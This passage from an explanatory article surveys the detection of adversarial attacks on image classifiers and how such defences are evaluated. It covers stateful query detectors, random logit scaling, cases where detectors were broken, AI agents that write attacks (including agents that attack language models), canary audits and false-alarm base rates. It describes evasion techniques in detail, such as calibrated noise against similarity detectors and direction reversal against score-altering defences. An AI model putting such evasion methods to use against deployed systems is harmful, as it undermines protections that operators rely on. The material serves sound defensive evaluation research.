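In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang look for such an attack by checking whether queries resemble one another and whether the network's answers follow a trend as the attacker makes progress.

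The method first rounds pixel values coarsely, which often removes small changes, and adds a secret random offset to make the rounding hard to predict. It then compares randomly chosen segments of each image with segments from earlier queries. For CIFAR-10, it takes 45 segments and treats an image as a near-copy if more than 33 match.

Similarity alone would cause many false alarms, because a security camera also sends nearly identical pictures. The second phase therefore takes each group of at least 15 similar queries and follows the probability of one class over time. It applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether each value helps to predict later ones:

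Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, and rₖ is the correlation between answers that are k queries apart. Suppose the test compares only neighbouring answers (k = 1). If 15 answers have a correlation of 0.6, Q is about 6.6, and unrelated answers would produce a value that high only about 1% of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%, so it would raise one here. With a correlation of 0.2, Q is about 0.7, a value that unrelated answers often reach, so it would not.

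The researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among photographs and camera pictures. Across five attack methods, the detector's average true positive rate rounded to 100% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and averaged 6% on ImageNet, where it reached 9% for one attack. Blacklight, an earlier detector that uses only similarity, had average false positive rates of 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet. Tuning it removed the false positives but reduced its true positive rate to 67% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet.

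The system also detected attacks early, after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Two of the attacks normally need at least 20,000 queries to succeed.

An adaptive attacker can send test queries to find how much random noise makes two images look unrelated, then add that much noise to every query. Lee, Fang and Chang tried this with 20 images from each dataset and up to 50,000 queries per image, and no attack succeeded. But the same approach succeeded against Blacklight with its standard settings for 35% or 55% of the ImageNet images, depending on the attack, though for none of the CIFAR-10 images.

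This experiment tested only the similarity phase. The complete system raises an alarm only if both phases detect something suspicious, so an attacker who can disguise the trend in the answers, perhaps by sending queries in a different order, doesn't need to disguise the images. The method also doesn't address attacks computed on a substitute network, which may need only one query to the real network.

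### Disguising the scores

A defender can also make the answers less informative. In *Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all the logits by a random positive number m, which changes with every query:

z′ = m · z, with m drawn evenly from the range a to b

The order of the logits stays the same, so the label and the accuracy do not change. But the ratio between any two probabilities becomes:

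p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m

The photograph of the truck has a true probability of 0.95 for "truck". With m = 0.5, the network reports 0.76. The attacker finds a change that lowers the logit for "truck" from 9 to 8, which reduces the true probability to 0.88. If m is 2 this time, the network reports 0.98. The attacker sees the reported probability rise and discards a helpful change.

Attackers in the experiments had 10,000 queries and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the Square attack, which tries random square patches of noise, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. With the defence, and m between 0.5 and 1,000, it succeeded on 22% to 43% of images, depending on the network.

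But NES, an attack that estimates gradients from many slightly different queries, still succeeded on 47% to 80% of the images against the same defence. Those higher figures better indicate how much the defence protects, because a sensible attacker would use whichever method works best.

An attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. In a separate test with the Square attack, averaging ten answers raised the success rate from 36–40% to 43–55%, but required ten times as many queries per step. Wider ranges of m were harder to average out.

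The widest range, with m between 0.5 and 1,000, adds noise and also leaves the attacker with little information beyond the label in most answers. In about 99% of queries, m is above 10. If "truck" leads by 3, multiplying the logits by 10 is enough to reduce the runner-up's probability to about one in ten trillion. Users lose the same information. The expected calibration error, which measures how far the network's confidence is from its actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.5%.

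Smaller values of m preserve the ratio between two logit gaps, such as the lead of "truck" over "automobile" and its lead over "frog", because every logit is multiplied by the same number. An attacker who receives all the probabilities with enough precision could calculate this ratio from a single query.

A defence that alters scores by a fixed rule can be easier to evade. Dashtbani and colleagues also attacked AAA, which adjusts the scores so that the attacker's measure of progress rises and falls in waves. The Square attack tends to get stuck in the dips, and it succeeded on 46% of images. When the attackers reversed direction after every ten failed attempts, they succeeded on 81%, although the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

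Random logit scaling never changes the label, so it offers little protection against attacks that use only labels. Those attacks usually need thousands of queries, while a score-based attack may need dozens. A defender who disguises the scores and monitors the query history might therefore force attackers to use the attacks that are easiest to notice, but neither paper tested the two defences together.

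## What evidence would show that a detector works?

One successful attack shows that a detector fails, but it is much harder to show that a detector works. If every attack in a test fails, either the detector is good or the attacks were poor, and the detection rate looks the same in both cases. A proof that the detector works would settle the question, but few detectors have one.

### A record of short-lived results

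In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their papers suggested, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. An attacker who knew about the detectors could evade all ten.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested against attacks designed for them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and got past them all using well-known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind these defences replied, and all twelve accepted the results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty published defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

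Tramèr and colleagues found that defenders often reused attacks that had beaten earlier defences, without adapting them to the new defence. They suspected that earlier papers had encouraged this by describing only the final, successful attack and not the steps that led to it.

### How the tests went wrong

A detector tested only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it may rely on a trait that other attacks lack. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector split each image into components, ordered from those along which normal images vary most to those along which they vary least. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusually large values in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to pixels at the edges of the images, which are almost always black in normal digits. Standard attacks make some of them slightly brighter. When Carlini and Wagner changed the attack to leave the last components alone,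 the detector missed it. On CIFAR-10, even standard attacks produced no detectable difference in those components.

An adaptive attack can also fail because its loss function is a poor measure of success. Tramèr and colleagues examined a speech recognition detector that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and flags the recording if the result differs from the start of the full transcription. The defenders tested it with an attack that could change the sound without limit, yet the attack sometimes failed. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original recording, so the attack itself must have been flawed.

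Tramèr and colleagues couldn't identify the fault because the defenders had not released the code for their attack. Tramèr and colleagues' own version steered the partial transcription towards the start of the phrase they wanted. Steering it towards the current full transcription would have made the two parts of the loss conflict, because that transcription is often wrong until the search ends. Their attack always succeeded, and the median distortion rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps.

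An attack's loss can describe its goal correctly but have gradients that are hard to follow. One defence gave each class a fixed point in feature space and gave each image the label of the nearest point. It used the negative distances as logits, so the winning logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 24% under standard attacks, which work poorly with such large gaps between logits. When Tramèr and colleagues moved the features directly towards each wrong class's point, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

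Defences that use randomness need particularly careful testing. Mixup inference blends an image with other randomly chosen images and averages the network's logits over the blends. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks on each image and averaging the resulting changes, which reduced accuracy to about 57%. Averaging several failed attacks seldom produces a good one, so Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every step of a single attack, averaging each gradient over many blends. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network achieved without the defence.

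Implementation faults can accidentally make a defence look strong. One defence that combined several networks had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn any image a uniform grey, so a ten-class network should do no better than 10%. The code applied exponentials and logarithms that cancelled out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and strengthened the attack, which reduced accuracy from 57% to less than 5% when pixels could change by up to 0.031.

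The attack code for *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* had a different fault. As described earlier, it did not rescale the gradient. A sign of this was that two loss functions that normally perform within a few percentage points of each other had success rates of 8.5% and 32%. The detector, which counts how many attack steps it takes to change the label, had the same fault and would probably have worked better without it.

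Some attacks simply stop too early. Another group of networks, trained to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. The defenders had used only ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Defenders' attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
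| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, which suggested that it had converged. But it still missed adversarial examples that another attack found. That attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the network misclassifies and moves back towards the original.

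### Can anyone automate the test?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can fully evaluate a defence, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a detector could look for the traces of one attack and miss all others. Testing against a fixed set of attacks is therefore only a basic check.

AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, can make a defence look stronger than it is. Its developers tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

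The argument is weaker against a program that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can do this, using 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level. In the conference version, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the research defences.

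In the earlier version, the best agent got the research code for 31 of the 51 defences to run in a suitable form and obtained usable gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of these, and a full attack succeeded on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. An agent may therefore fail because the code is hard to work with rather than because the defence is strong.

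*Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose attack algorithms against language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current agents can do. The paper argues that all defences should at least be tested against automated attacks of this kind. That seems a reasonable minimum, but a detector that withstands these attacks still needs testing by people who look for its particular weaknesses.

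### Planting difficult cases during training

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, propose another addition to standard tests, because average robust accuracy gives little information about the images that a defence protects worst. They plant "canaries", training images with deliberately false labels, and test how easily an attack can restore the true labels.

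The auditor first trains a reference network on the normal data and finds the most likely wrong class for each image. If m(x) is the lead of the correct class over that runner-up, the image's score is:

m(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓ m(x)‖₁

The last factor adds up the sizes of all the gradient's entries, so the score estimates how small an attacker could make the lead. Suppose one truck has a lead of 3 and a gradient sum of 80, while another has a lead of 2 and a gradient sum of 20. With ε = 8/255, their scores are about 0.5 and 1.4. The first truck is the better canary because an attacker can remove its lead more easily, even though that lead starts larger.

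The audit then has three steps:

1. Give the images with the lowest scores their runner-up labels, so that a truck might become an "automobile".
2. Train a new network on the altered data, using the defence under test.
3. Take the canaries that the network gives their false labels, and use PGD to look for a small change that restores the true ones.

Jung and Szyller relabelled 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested three forms of adversarial training with a budget of 8/255:

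| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries given their false label | Of those, true label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three methods have similar robust accuracy but differ much more on canaries. With PGD training, half the budget was enough to restore 61% of the canaries whose false labels the model had learned.

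However, the gap between 91.1% and 36.8% overstates what the canaries reveal, because restoring a true label moves the network towards what the image shows, while an ordinary attack moves it away. Jung and Szyller also matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar score. The network gave 119 of these 500 images their runner-up label, and PGD restored the true label for 118 of them, or 99%. The weak spots were therefore already there, and planting canaries made them show up more often. Of the 500 canaries, 337 got their false labels, and 307 of those returned to their true labels.

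Jung and Szyller also tested two certified defences. One of them, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the image and proves a distance within which no change to the image can alter its label. That distance averaged 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack changed a canary's label within its guaranteed distance, but the guarantees protected canaries much less than ordinary images.

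Canaries don't solve the problem of weak attacks, because the audit uses the same fixed attack throughout. If a bug in the code corrupts the gradients, the attack may fail on the canaries too. The audit also requires training a new network, and Jung and Szyller tested only classifiers. To audit a detector, the attack would also have to make the detector accept each altered canary.

### When most alarms are false

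Even an accurate detection rate can mislead if attacks are rare. Suppose that a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and that its detector catches 99% of attacks:

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, a reviewer would check about 500 alarms for every attack found. At 1%, it would be about 100. If the system rejects flagged inputs automatically, it turns away thousands of legitimate ones to stop 99 attacks. That may be acceptable if each attack is very damaging and a rejected user can try again.

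For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about 0.01%. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so a detector with this rate would flag about one of them by mistake, too few to measure the rate reliably. The calculation also assumes that the detector catches 99% of the attacks the system actually faces. If attackers know how to evade it, the real alarms may disappear, leaving only false ones.

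### What a credible report contains

- The report states what the attacker knows about the classifier, the detector and the training data, and how much the attacker may change the input. The main results come from attackers who know the detector. Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving results for unaware attackers to an appendix.
- The attack targets the whole system, including any preprocessing and randomness, and counts as successful only if the system accepts the altered input and gets it wrong. The researchers show that more steps and restarts no longer help, that a very different kind of attack does no better, and that an attack with no limit on the change always succeeds.
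- The report gives robust accuracy at a fixed false positive rate, which should suit the intended use. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole curve that relates the two. They also recommend using more datasets than MNIST.
- The report measures the cost of evasion as the extra distortion, queries or computing time compared with attacking the same classifier without the detector. Carlini and colleagues also encourage attackers to report their failed attempts.
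- The researchers release code for the detector and their attacks, with trained models and working instructions. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it. Publishing code isn't always enough, since Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code and could get only 46 to run.
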